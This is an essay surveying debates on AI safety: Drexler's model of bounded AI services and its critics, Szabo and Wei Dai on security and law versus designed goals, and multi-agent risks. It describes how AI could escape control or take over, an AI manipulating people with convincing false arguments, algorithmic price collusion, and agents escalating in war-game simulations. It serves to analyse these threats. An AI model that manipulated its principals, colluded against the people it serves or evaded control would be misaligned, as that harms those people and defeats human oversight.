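Drexler thought in 2019 that developers would gain nothing by building a general agent instead of a collection of AI services. In his view, a collection that can develop any new service can already do whatever a general agent could do, and its parts can check and compete with one another. If he is wrong and general agents work better, developers might build them even if services are safer.

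Shah doubted this because of how machine learning had developed. In computer vision and language processing, researchers first built systems from separately designed parts. These were later outperformed by systems that learned the whole task at once, from input to output, and he thought the same was happening in robotics. He expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computing power, and general agents to outperform them at most tasks later.

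Ngo described a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make sure are safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent.

He used his own essay as an example. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, and he revised that impression as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide this work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. He objected to requiring each part of an AI to do a job that people can specify or understand, because the best divisions may be ones that only training can find. He had no objection to AI made of parts, and noted that a brain has parts too.

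Something must also decide which services to combine for a new task. Ngo thought this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow complicated plans for as long as they took. An overseer with goals of its own could use all the other services to pursue them. For part of this job, Drexler suggested representing tasks and services as long lists of numbers and matching each new task with the services whose numbers are closest to its own. This method could find a suitable translator among a million services, but it is less clear how it would direct a two-year project that changes as it goes along.

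Ngo accepted more of the model than these objections suggest. He thought services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general AI. But he still wanted technical researchers to concentrate on agents. He argued that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes four and a half. So if agents are much more dangerous than services, modest progress on agents could be worth more than much greater progress on services, unless work on services is far easier. He was less sure of this than of his other points.

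Wei Dai argued that if services can help people build anything, someone could use them to build a general agent as soon as they were good enough, so the two might arrive almost together. Shah answered that existing methods produced systems that plan over limited periods, and that nobody knew how to remove that limit. But he agreed that Drexler's arguments on this point weren't strong enough to convince everyone. Drexler expected people to build general agents eventually unless somebody prevented it.

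### What language models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, Drexler compared the report with what had happened since.

The main surprise was that one general language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, when he had pictured a separate specialised system for each service. He concluded that general ability makes it easier to specialise, because developers can adapt one model to a particular job with extra training or just with instructions.

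He admitted that this significantly but not decisively weakened one of his arguments. In 2019 he had said that packing every ability into one agent would make it needlessly complex, but language models showed that a single system could have very broad abilities. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably build them even though they didn't need to.

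Other parts of the report held up better. In 2019, following a suggestion by Stuart Russell, Drexler proposed that AI could learn what people approve of by reading news, fiction, law and advice columns, and that another service could consult the resulting model before acting. Language models do contain this kind of knowledge. Drexler also pointed out that most AI nightmare scenarios involve felonies, so just checking plans against the law would rule out many of them.

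He found the evidence on goals mixed. A language model can be highly capable without any lasting aim, which fits his view. But it can also play almost any character, including one that plots to conquer the world, and a model that plays such a character well enough has in effect become a system with that aim. He said this was far from reassuring.

Language models therefore support both sides. Shah was right that broad training would beat separate, hand-designed parts. Drexler was right that a broadly capable system could do bounded jobs for many different people without pursuing a project of its own. He was wrong that the parts would be narrow, but their tasks still could be, depending on how people use them.

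### Whether AI wants anything

Drexler (2025) returned to the question of goals in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, tracing animals' goals to evolution. Every ancestor of every animal alive today survived long enough to reproduce. Evolution selected whole organisms for this, so self-preservation underlies everything else they do. AI developers instead select the parameters, designs and training methods that perform well on tasks, and they don't reward a model for continuing to exist.

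Drexler compares AI with domestic animals. Farmers bred cattle to be docile and productive, even though those traits would make them worse at surviving in the wild. AI systems are likewise selected for being useful and pleasing to people. Drexler calls the result "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, draws on the same argument. He says people use "goal" for two different things, the fixed drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, temporary targets of digital systems. He adds that a current system will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything. That fairly describes a chatbot waiting for a question, but we can infer little from it about a system told to run a business for a year.

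The comparison with evolution is a good answer to anyone who assumes that an intelligent machine must fear death because people do. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument doesn't rely on selection for survival. They expect that selecting AI systems for success at tasks will produce goal-seeking, and Drexler says developers do select for that success.

He has a partial reply, which is that learning to win a game doesn't teach a system to want to play often, or to play at all. Any persistence it acquires applies only within the game. This is convincing for short tasks with a clear end, but as tasks get longer, the persistence that helps complete them looks more like the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

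Despite his title, Drexler accepts that AI could acquire drives in several ways. Language models learn from text by people who value their lives and seek power, and can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them. Drives could also come from training through long interaction with an environment, a design that maintains goals over time, or economic pressure on companies that AI runs. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* similarly concludes that advanced AI need not seek power by default but may face pressures to do so.

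The distinction between contingent and inevitable drives matters if developers can identify and avoid the dangerous choices, but less so if those choices are also the profitable ones.

### A framework and its readers

In January 2026 Drexler drew 27 of his recent articles together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. Its central idea is that intelligence is a resource people can apply to a project, not an entity that might cooperate or rebel. He uses the way institutions carry out large projects as an example. Some teams propose plans, other people choose between them, operating units carry out limited tasks on fixed budgets, and reviewers report what went wrong. Institutions have sent spacecraft to the Moon this way without anyone involved understanding everything. He thinks that very capable AI could work in each of these roles while people still made the decisions.

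He also concedes more than he did in 2019. He writes that unified agents "may be developed" and that arguments about instrumental convergence are often right about systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals. He presents the framework as a set of options and doesn't predict which people will take.

Some readers on LessWrong found the essay close to unreadable. They complained that it offered large metaphors instead of mechanisms, never explained what it means to call intelligence a resource, and didn't show how "structured workflows" would keep a superintelligent system under control. Several suspected that an AI had written much of it. Drexler had explained in a note that Anthropic's model Claude identified and summarised the main ideas from his articles, and that he then directed the revisions and edited the result.

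One substantive complaint concerned Drexler's claim that optimisation means using as few resources as possible. A critic replied that this is simply false, since a salesman tries to sell as much as he can. Drexler's claim is true of bounded tasks, such as delivering one report by Friday, where the best system is the one that uses the fewest resources. But it fails for open-ended tasks like the salesman's, where more resources are always useful. The dispute is over whether important tasks can be bounded.

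The complaints appeared under *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a post whose author had recommended the essay. He agreed that it was a poor place to start and changed his recommendation, but he still defended the work as a whole. He thought Drexler was trying to change the categories in which people think about AI, so a single piece may make little sense until you have read several, and critics often reject a simpler claim than the one Drexler made. He said Drexler's writing had been singularly helpful to his own judgement. Another reader had just recommended it to someone who was trying to control AI by breaking tasks into parts.

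The defence shows that the work can be useful, but it doesn't supply the missing mechanisms. The 2019 report describes more of them, including the research loop, the fixed releases and the limits on memory and information. But it gives the least detail on Ngo's question of how a collection of bounded services would carry out a long, unfamiliar project without an agent-like overseer. The post's author acknowledged that Drexler says little about many important questions, and one participant in the 2019 discussion recalled that he had ignored such questions when others raised them.

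### The risks that services bring

Drexler warned in 2019 that AI services carry risks of their own. They could help people build dangerous agents, since a collection of services that can build anything can build those too. They could make criminals and hostile governments more capable. Even when used for legitimate purposes, they could put people out of work or threaten their privacy. He also worried that groups of services might interact in unplanned ways and begin to behave like an agent. He thought that systems people deliberately set to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, would be particularly hard to deal with.

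He included harmful products that people welcome, such as games that AI makes more addictive. This became the main worry in his 2025 essay. Even without disobeying anyone, a system that developers select for pleasing people may become very good at giving them what they appear to want, at the expense of their judgement and abilities. Social media already does some of this.

In *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Scott Alexander welcomed the report as a fresh contribution but remarked that its claims all start to sound the same after a while. According to an abstract of the review, he thought services might be safer and easier to control than agents, but still worried about malicious users and about whether such systems would work for the general good.

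Wei Dai's deeper objection was to how Drexler divided the subject. The report treats the behaviour of AI as fairly manageable and leaves open what people will choose to do with it. Wei Dai wanted researchers to ask how to design systems of people and AI that minimise the total risk, because AI may make human mistakes worse. Shah suggested services to help with this, such as one that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. Wei Dai asked how anyone would train it with so few past examples, when each new technology differs from the last. He feared that the services people most need for safety would be among the last to arrive, long after simpler and more dangerous ones were available to everyone.

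### Drexler's objections to an aligned ruler

One answer to all these dangers is the original plan of Friendly AI, to put a single well-meaning agent in charge. Drexler rejects this plan. He thinks it is impossible to define human values in a way that people would generally accept, or to build a system that they would trust to optimise the world. He also thinks that anyone who tried to take control, openly or in secret, would struggle to avoid provoking powerful opponents to strike first.

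Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition so that programmers would not have to agree on a list of values. But they would still need everyone else to accept the procedure, including how it weighs a strong preference held by a few people against a weak one held by many.

The second objection is that other people might be unable to trust an AI even if its values were good. A government on the other side of the world might have no way to check them. The third objection is that governments that can't check therefore have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A defender of the plan could answer that a fast enough AI would leave them no time to attack. But its builders would then have to rely on secrecy and speed, which would make it harder for anyone else to find their mistakes.

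These objections are arguments against attempting the plan, but they don't rule out an AI gaining that much power anyway, since an agent with bad goals wouldn't need anybody's trust. Drexler proposes countering that danger by using AI services to build strong physical defences before such an agent appears.

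## The case for security and law in place of designed goals

Drexler's plan to build strong defences before a dangerous agent appears is one version of the wider view that safety should not depend on an AI's goals. A bank relies on a vault, and on police to arrest people who break into it, so it doesn't need to check that everyone who walks past is honest. People who hold this view want secure computers, laws and physical defences to provide similar protection against AI.

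Nick Szabo made the bluntest case, calling AI "goals" a vague and anthropomorphic subject and arguing that the only useful questions were about computer security, above all the security of property rights. The cryptographer Wei Dai quoted and answered him in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012). The two had studied the same subject at the same university and come up with similar ideas for digital money. Dai had once shared Szabo's view, and he wrote Crypto++, an open-source encryption library, partly to help protect people from future superintelligences.

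### Why a good cipher resists a cleverer attacker

Szabo's example was symmetric-key encryption, in which the sender and the receiver share a secret key. It relies on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A key of 128 binary digits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Each extra digit doubles that time but adds almost no work for the user. A quantum computer could search faster, but doubling the length of the key offsets the speedup.

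Szabo argued that if one-way functions exist, no computer can break a cipher properly built on them, however intelligent its software and whatever its goals, so the user doesn't need to understand what the attacker wants. He hoped for equally strong security against malware.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though decades of failed attacks make it reasonable to bet that they do. The guarantee also covers only the mathematics. An attacker who can't break a cipher may still steal the key from a badly written program or persuade the key's owner to reveal it.

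In comments posted on LessWrong as nickLW, Szabo recommended work on security that "mathematically prevents" algorithms from violating particular rights. He expected specialised algorithms to stay far ahead of general ones, so that people could deal with dangers as they arrived, one algorithm at a time. General language models count against that forecast, but his case for security doesn't depend on it, because security that holds against any program will also hold against a general one.

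### Least authority

Encryption doesn't protect a computer from a program that its owner has chosen to run. On an ordinary home computer, a card game may run with all the authority of the person who opened it, so it could read her letters and delete her photographs. The principle of *least authority* is to give each program only the access its task needs. The card game would get a window to draw in and a file for its scores, so an attacker who took over the game could do no more than spoil the scores.

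Szabo's evidence that this could work was a 2004 technical report on Polaris, a system for Windows XP. Polaris ran programs such as a word processor in restricted accounts and gave them access to a document only when the user opened it. A virus in one document therefore couldn't reach the rest of the user's files.

Mark Miller, one of the designers of Polaris, later applied the idea to AI with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann in *Gaming the Future* (2022). They hope for a world of many intelligent players, human and artificial, who cooperate voluntarily because none of them can easily attack the others. In the kind of computer system they favour, a program can use a file or a service only if it holds a *capability*, a reference that also carries permission. Programs can pass on the capabilities they hold but can't forge them. An AI that sorts a company's invoices would hold capabilities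 only for the invoices. Its employer wouldn't have to know what the AI might do with the payroll, because the AI couldn't access it.

Least authority also limits the damage from mistakes. If a system has 500 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a security hole, the chance that at least one part has a hole is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. In an ordinary system, a single hole may give an attacker access to everything, whereas least authority limits the attacker to what the flawed part could reach.

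The method helps least with jobs that require wide access. An AI that runs a whole company needs the company's bank accounts, contracts and email, so it would have access to all of them even under least authority.

### Attack and defence

Dai changed his mind partly because he thought attackers had the advantage in every field of security except cryptography. Eight years after the Polaris report, malware still easily compromised the latest operating systems. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which specialists wrote to make computers more secure, had contained flaws that let attackers in. He thought physical and computer security had progressed too little for people to hope to defend their property against smarter intelligences. He described Friendly AI as an offensive approach to the same problem, in which its builders' AI takes over the world so that nobody has to defend against all the other AIs.

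Two years later, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL software that let strangers read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys, even though the ciphers were sound.

AI has since strengthened the attackers. OpenAI classifies its models by how much serious harm they could do. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" level for cyber attacks. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model could reach the next level, "Critical", by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

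The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also found rapid progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. These test results are evidence of ability, not of how often attacks happen.

These results support Dai's pessimism, but defenders can use the same abilities. A company that finds a flaw before releasing its software can fix it before anyone attacks. In August 2025, automated systems competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

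*Formal verification* goes further than finding bugs one at a time by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Until recently, it was too expensive for most software. Researchers spent about twenty person-years on the proof for the core of the seL4 operating system, announced in 2009, even though that core has fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In 2024, Drexler asked in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, what would follow if people could develop flawless software easily, quickly and at scale.

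AI has become much better at proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Programmers also use Lean to verify software, so AI could make verification much less work. This is only indirect evidence, though, because proving a theorem is different from working out everything that a browser or a hospital's records system has to do.

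Easy verification would weaken Dai's objection for new software. It would help less with the old code in power stations, hospitals and homes, because attackers can already search that code for flaws and replacing it may take years.

### Can anyone define "secure" without goals?

Dai had another reason for giving up Szabo's view. He thought security, in its most general form, can't be defined without referring to goals. Suppose a man builds an impregnable fortress, and an unfriendly AI sends him a philosophical argument that is wrong but extremely convincing. He gives up his own goals and adopts the AI's. The AI never broke into the fortress, but it would be odd to say his property was secure. The AI could also use such an argument on one of his robot servants, which would then serve the AI while thinking it still served him.

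To say that the AI has subverted the man rather than taught him something, we have to compare what he wants now with what he would have wanted without the deception. This comparison is close to Yudkowsky's idea of volition. Fred is better off if he changes his choice of box because someone tells him where the diamond is, but not if he changes it because of a lie. Dai concluded that fully solving security is not very different from solving Friendliness.

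Szabo suggested *postconditions* as a more modest substitute for goals. A postcondition is a statement, written by the programmer, that must be true when a program finishes. For a program that sorts a list, the postcondition is that the list is in order and contains the same items as before. Szabo imagined a world in which computers always check postconditions and other software ignores the output of any program that has violated one.

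A postcondition would work well for sorting, but nobody knows how to write one that rules out manipulation while allowing honest persuasion. Formal verification has the same limit, because it proves that a program meets a specification that a person still has to write. A program that guarantees a safe opens only with the owner's key can't also guarantee that the owner had a good reason to use it.

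Dai's conclusion is about solving security completely, and societies manage without doing that. Judges don't need a theory of human values to cancel a contract in which one party deceived the other. Rough legal definitions, such as that of deception, might be enough against an AI somewhat more persuasive than the best human swindler, but they would be much less useful against one that could also persuade the judge.

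Friendliness also depends on security. One participant in the discussion pointed out that anyone who broke into a Friendly AI could change its goals. The reply was that such an AI could guard its hardware and repair its own bugs. But that would leave the flaws in its reasoning, which are hard to tell apart from failures of Friendliness.

### Szabo's answer

Szabo replied to Dai that law was the other important thing to study. He thought law was already an offensive approach to security, if Dai wanted one. Millions of clever people had developed it over more than a thousand years and tested it every day on real agents with very different values. He didn't think a philosophy invented from scratch could come close to competing with it.

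Law does have an advantage that Friendly AI lacks, which is that it doesn't require people to want the same things. Two merchants who dislike each other can still trade if each expects to lose by breaking the contract. In simple terms, a punishment deters an agent when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught and punished, *F* is what the punishment costs the agent, and *G* is what it gains from the crime. A fine of $100,000 deters a theft of $10,000 if the thief's chance of paying it is above 10%.

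A lawyer in the discussion thought Szabo had idealised the law. In practice it is coercion, carried out by individuals such as police officers, who may care little about its principles. It also has "backdoors", since legislators can override almost any rule the courts have developed. An AI that was good at lobbying might find it easier to change the law than to break it.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, raised the more serious objection. He accepted that contracts and property rights help to create wealth, but noted that financiers often outwit their regulators. He added that the legal system depends on the loyalty of the people who enforce it and on citizens' agreement about what is right. Above all, the weak are easier to restrain than the strong. He thought civilian control of the armed forces was a better comparison than ordinary law enforcement. Coups have become rarer in developed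 countries, but he credited changes in ideology and technology more than law.

A powerful AI might reduce *p* in the inequality by hiding what it did. If it could take over the courts and the police, *F* would fall to zero, whatever punishment the law prescribed.

But Shulman conceded a good deal to Szabo. He thought that if people could easily enforce laws on advanced AIs, the situation would be fairly manageable, even if the AIs were superhuman at everything and had alien goals. If only other AIs are fast and capable enough to enforce those laws, though, people must be able to trust the enforcers, so the alignment problem remains for them. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to build AI agents that refuse to break the law would also require developers to design respect for law into the agents' goals.

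### Hibbard's complaint about politics

Laws can also apply to the people who build AI. Hibbard (2003) made such laws his main demand in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, where he accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress produced would be completely unworkable. He had also argued that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard answered that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions.

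Hibbard also did not think that researchers would decide what goals AIs had. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on the five-thousand-dollar computers on researchers' desks, so they would belong to wealthy organisations. Corporations would give them the goal of profit, and governments would give them the goal of political and military power. A researcher with better intentions would publish his breakthrough, sell it or lose it to the state, as had happened to some work on cryptography in the 1970s. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to force governments to regulate these organisations, with an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. He compared this to the regulation of cars, household chemicals and pollution.

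He also complained that the institute's guidelines did not rigorously define terms such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken". He saw this as a political risk, because a company could define the terms to suit itself and still claim to follow the guidelines.

Hibbard was right about ownership, since a few rich companies now build the most capable models and choose how they should behave. But he doesn't share Szabo's view that goals are irrelevant. He wanted regulation so that the largest AIs would have values that protect everyone, which makes his proposal a way to achieve alignment rather than a replacement for it. It also faces a milder form of Shulman's problem, because the organisations that most need regulating are among the hardest to regulate.

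### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that most defences against misuse should be *downstream*, in the places where an attack would do its harm. Their example is phishing, in which criminals use emails to trick people into giving up their passwords. A language model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for a sales campaign or a fraud, because the email may look the same. Unless the model refuses every such request, which would make it useless, it will sometimes help criminals. An email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead, and it works whichever model wrote the message.

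They take a similar view of AI that behaves badly without anyone intending it. They recommend familiar engineering protections, including monitoring, fail-safes and limits on access, and argue that safety depends more on how much power people give AI than on how intelligent it is. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. If it spreads faster, downstream defences are still a good idea, but there will be less time to build them.

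*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives a different reason to seek safety measures outside the model. Even AI that does exactly what its users want could be disastrous, because it would speed up science, which uncovers dangers as well as benefits. In 1954, for example, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would be inert.

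Nielsen argues that any deep enough understanding of the world can serve both good and bad ends. Researchers who learn to control how a virus spreads or avoids the immune system could design better gene therapies, but the same knowledge could help someone start a pandemic. Developers try to separate the two uses with guardrails, which he thinks are fragile. Evo 2 is a model trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, so it is very poor at generating human viruses. But Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that someone could quickly undo this with further training, and companies that develop gene therapies have a commercial reason to try.

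Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI to making matches that can't start a dangerous fire. Societies made fire safer by changing building materials, writing fire codes and installing alarms, rather than by redesigning matches. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen calls this approach "external alignment", and warns that it is slower and more expensive than work on the AI itself, and that companies have less reason to pay for it. Airlines invest in safety because passengers notice crashes. Nobody can trace a dangerous discovery to a single product that easily, so whoever made it possible will not lose customers.

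The comparison with matches is incomplete because an AI, unlike a match, could look for gaps in the rules meant to contain it. Defences that work against accidents may therefore fail against an AI. Nielsen accepts that AI might escape human control, but treats such an AI as one example of a technology too destructive to defend against.

Nielsen's argument also applies more strongly to some kinds of aligned AI than to others. If many companies sell obedient AIs, some customers will ask for dangerous things, or remove the guardrails so that they can. The original plan for Friendly AI was to have a single AI powerful enough to stop them. Nielsen's argument is therefore a reason not to rely on alignment in a competitive market, but for someone who trusts the original plan, it is also a reason to want that single AI.

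### Preparing the defences first

Drexler offers a way to get that protection without a single ruling AI. In Section 32 of his 2019 report, he argues that hostile superintelligent agents need not threaten a world that has prepared for them. AI services would reach a superhuman level before such agents existed. People could then use the services to design and mass-produce secure computers, better sensors and physical defences, with no superintelligent opponent to interfere. An agent that appeared later would face defenders who could draw on similar intelligence and far greater resources.

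The plan relies on the difference between being intelligent and having the means to act. An AI can design a weapon, but to build one it needs materials, energy and machines. If defenders control these and watch for attempts to acquire them, they can contain the AI without trusting it or knowing its goals.

All this depends on having time to prepare. Drexler expected some warning, because small successes and failures usually come before large ones. Small aircraft crashed before large ones, and low-power nuclear chain reactions came before nuclear explosions. He thought people who had already seen AI produce impressive surprises would be less astonished by an enormous one. But he added that if computers were already powerful enough for broadly superhuman AI and lacked only the software, change could be faster than anything seen before.

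Critics have also objected that a single agent may be able to observe, decide and act faster than a collection of services that has to consult people. Some therefore want aligned "guardian" agents to handle defense, which would again make safety depend on the goals of powerful AIs.

Another is that the preparation may meet opposition. Suppose the United States found a much more efficient way to run neural networks and kept it secret. It would then have superhuman services that other countries lacked, and could use them to dominate those countries instead of protecting everyone. The same factories and sensors would serve either purpose. Drexler has since argued in *AI Prospects* against betting the future on winning an AI arms race, and for stability through cooperation.

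Defenders would also need to know who was building what, but surveillance gives power to whoever conducts it. Nielsen hopes cryptography can help. With homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, a company that makes DNA could check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without seeing the rest of the order. Inspectors might use related methods to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. Nielsen admits that nobody yet knows how to build a complete surveillance system that keeps people safe without giving the authorities too much power.

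## The case that single-agent alignment misses the risks of many AIs

Drexler's services and Szabo's property rights both assume a world of many AI systems, where nobody has to trust one system with everything. Researchers on multi-agent safety also expect many systems, but they argue that AIs can do serious harm together even if each one does what its owner wants.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) survey these dangers in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which has more than forty contributors from universities, AI companies and non-profits. They say the vast majority of AI safety research has studied a single system, often with a single human in mind. They deliberately set aside the problem of aligning an AI with its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, and examine what can go wrong even after developers have solved that problem. The Australian Department of Industry,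 Science and Resources' *risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026) covers failures in how agents interact and in how organisations govern them.

### Two faithful AIs and a bad result

Suppose two farms draw water from the same underground source, and each farmer has an AI that controls the pumps. Each AI can hold back or pump hard. In each pair of numbers, the first is the value to farmer A and the second is the value to farmer B.

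| | B's AI holds back | B's AI pumps hard |
|---|---|---|
| **A's AI holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A's AI pumps hard** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's AI holds back, A's AI gets its farmer 5 by pumping hard or 3 by holding back. If B's AI pumps hard, A's AI gets its farmer 1 by pumping hard or 0 by holding back. Pumping hard is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both AIs pump hard and each farmer ends up with 1, when each could have had 3.

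Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither AI has misunderstood its farmer or pursued a goal of its own, so making the AIs more faithful wouldn't help. The farmers have to change the payoffs instead, for example by setting a fine of more than 2 for heavy pumping, which would reduce the payoff of 5 to less than 3.

Repetition can also help. Suppose the farms will face the same choice again next season with probability *d*, and each AI will pump hard forever once the other has. Holding back every season is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while pumping hard from now on is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. AIs that expect to deal with each other for years may therefore hold back without a fine, though a fine is still needed if they meet only once.

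*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical earthquake after which AI agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical aid together. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. If developers align each agent perfectly with its principal, the agents will have the same disagreements as their principals.

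### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* happens when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. To demonstrate this, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to move right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to move left, as Indian drivers do. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the trained pair failed in 31.

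The experimenters chose habits that were incompatible, so these numbers show how badly two sensible habits can combine, but not how often they will. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AIs get better at communicating. They don't expect the same of conflict or collusion, where greater ability may make the results worse.

*Conflict*, in their broad sense, covers any case where agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for someone and worse for nobody. The two pumps are an example. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models on similar problems, in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the agents were greedy or just bad at predicting how fast the fish would recover.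 More capable models would probably predict better but wouldn't necessarily be less greedy. The models are also at least two years old, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems.

In another simulation, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put AI agents in charge of eight countries. All five language models they tested escalated in some way, and arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. This is a reason not to let such models advise generals. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do in a real crisis, since a model in a war game may just be imitating war stories in its training data.

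*Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want. The best evidence for it comes from German petrol stations, many of which began in 2017 to use algorithms that set prices from data such as the weather and competitors' prices. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that this raised profit margins by 9% in areas where stations had competitors, and by 28% in areas with only two stations. The algorithms had apparently learned not to undercut each other.

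These programs were much simpler than language models, and the economists inferred collusion from the margins without seeing any agreement. But the case shows a problem that aligning each AI with its principal can't solve. Each algorithm served the station that used it, and none was meant to serve the drivers, who paid more.

### Harm with no single culprit

Andrew Critch (2021), a mathematician who had worked at MIRI, tried to connect high petrol prices to human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He told several stories in which AI leads to extinction although no single person, company or machine is mainly responsible.

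In the main story, software companies sell an AI that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The AI works so well that it soon takes over the managers' jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction and robot-run manufacturing, until they need nothing from anyone else. People enjoy cheap goods and generous retirement packages, while regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time everyone understands that these companies won't protect human life, people depend on them too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

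Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves, and it ends the same way each time. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that the result doesn't depend much on who carries out which step. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one of them, the others keep walking and she hurries to catch up. Similarly, if one company slowed down for safety, its rivals would take its customers and the process would continue.

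A shorter story involves two countries that each threaten to annihilate the other if attacked. One country's warning system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Critch argues that this can happen whether the final order comes from a machine or from a person who believes the alarm and has instructions to retaliate. Better sensors would help, and so would a relationship that didn't rest on such threats. He likewise recommends both making each agent care about human survival and reducing the competitive pressure on all of them.

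Some alignment researchers think the main story is about misaligned AI. Critch himself describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks that training tuned for productive business. These researchers argue that if a company's AI served its shareholders, it would secure some oxygen for them to breathe. A defender of the story can reply that the AI starts out loyal, but checking its decisions takes time. Each board gives up a few more checks because its rivals have done so, though each wishes that everyone would stop. These researchers still consider an AI clearly misaligned if it keeps its board happy while leading it towards death, however it got that way.

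The critics are right that the story doesn't show faithful AIs killing everyone. The example of the pumps shows only that faithful AIs can leave their principals worse off than necessary. How much worse depends on how much of a competitive disadvantage companies face if they keep caring about people. Suppose such companies reinvest 95% of their income, while the average company reinvests 99%, and growth is proportional to reinvestment. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, their share of it will have fallen to 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69%, of its original size. For competition to be deadly, their share would have to shrink faster than this, for instance because companies gain an advantage by acting without human approval or by taking what belongs to others.

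### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a fuller account of how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI does the work, less money will go to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want.

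The same applies to governments. A state that needs taxpayers has a reason to educate and listen to them, and a state that needs soldiers has to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could supply both the revenue and the force. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder version, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but no longer have much say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

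Protecting people in one area can make them more vulnerable in another. For example, Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. It would also leave companies free to spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising.

This argument from history and economics can't be tested directly, because no society has ever managed without human labour. The comparison with oil states offers some support, but Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its citizens still work and pay taxes, so its example shows only that such institutions can survive when the state depends less on its citizens, not when it stops depending on them entirely.

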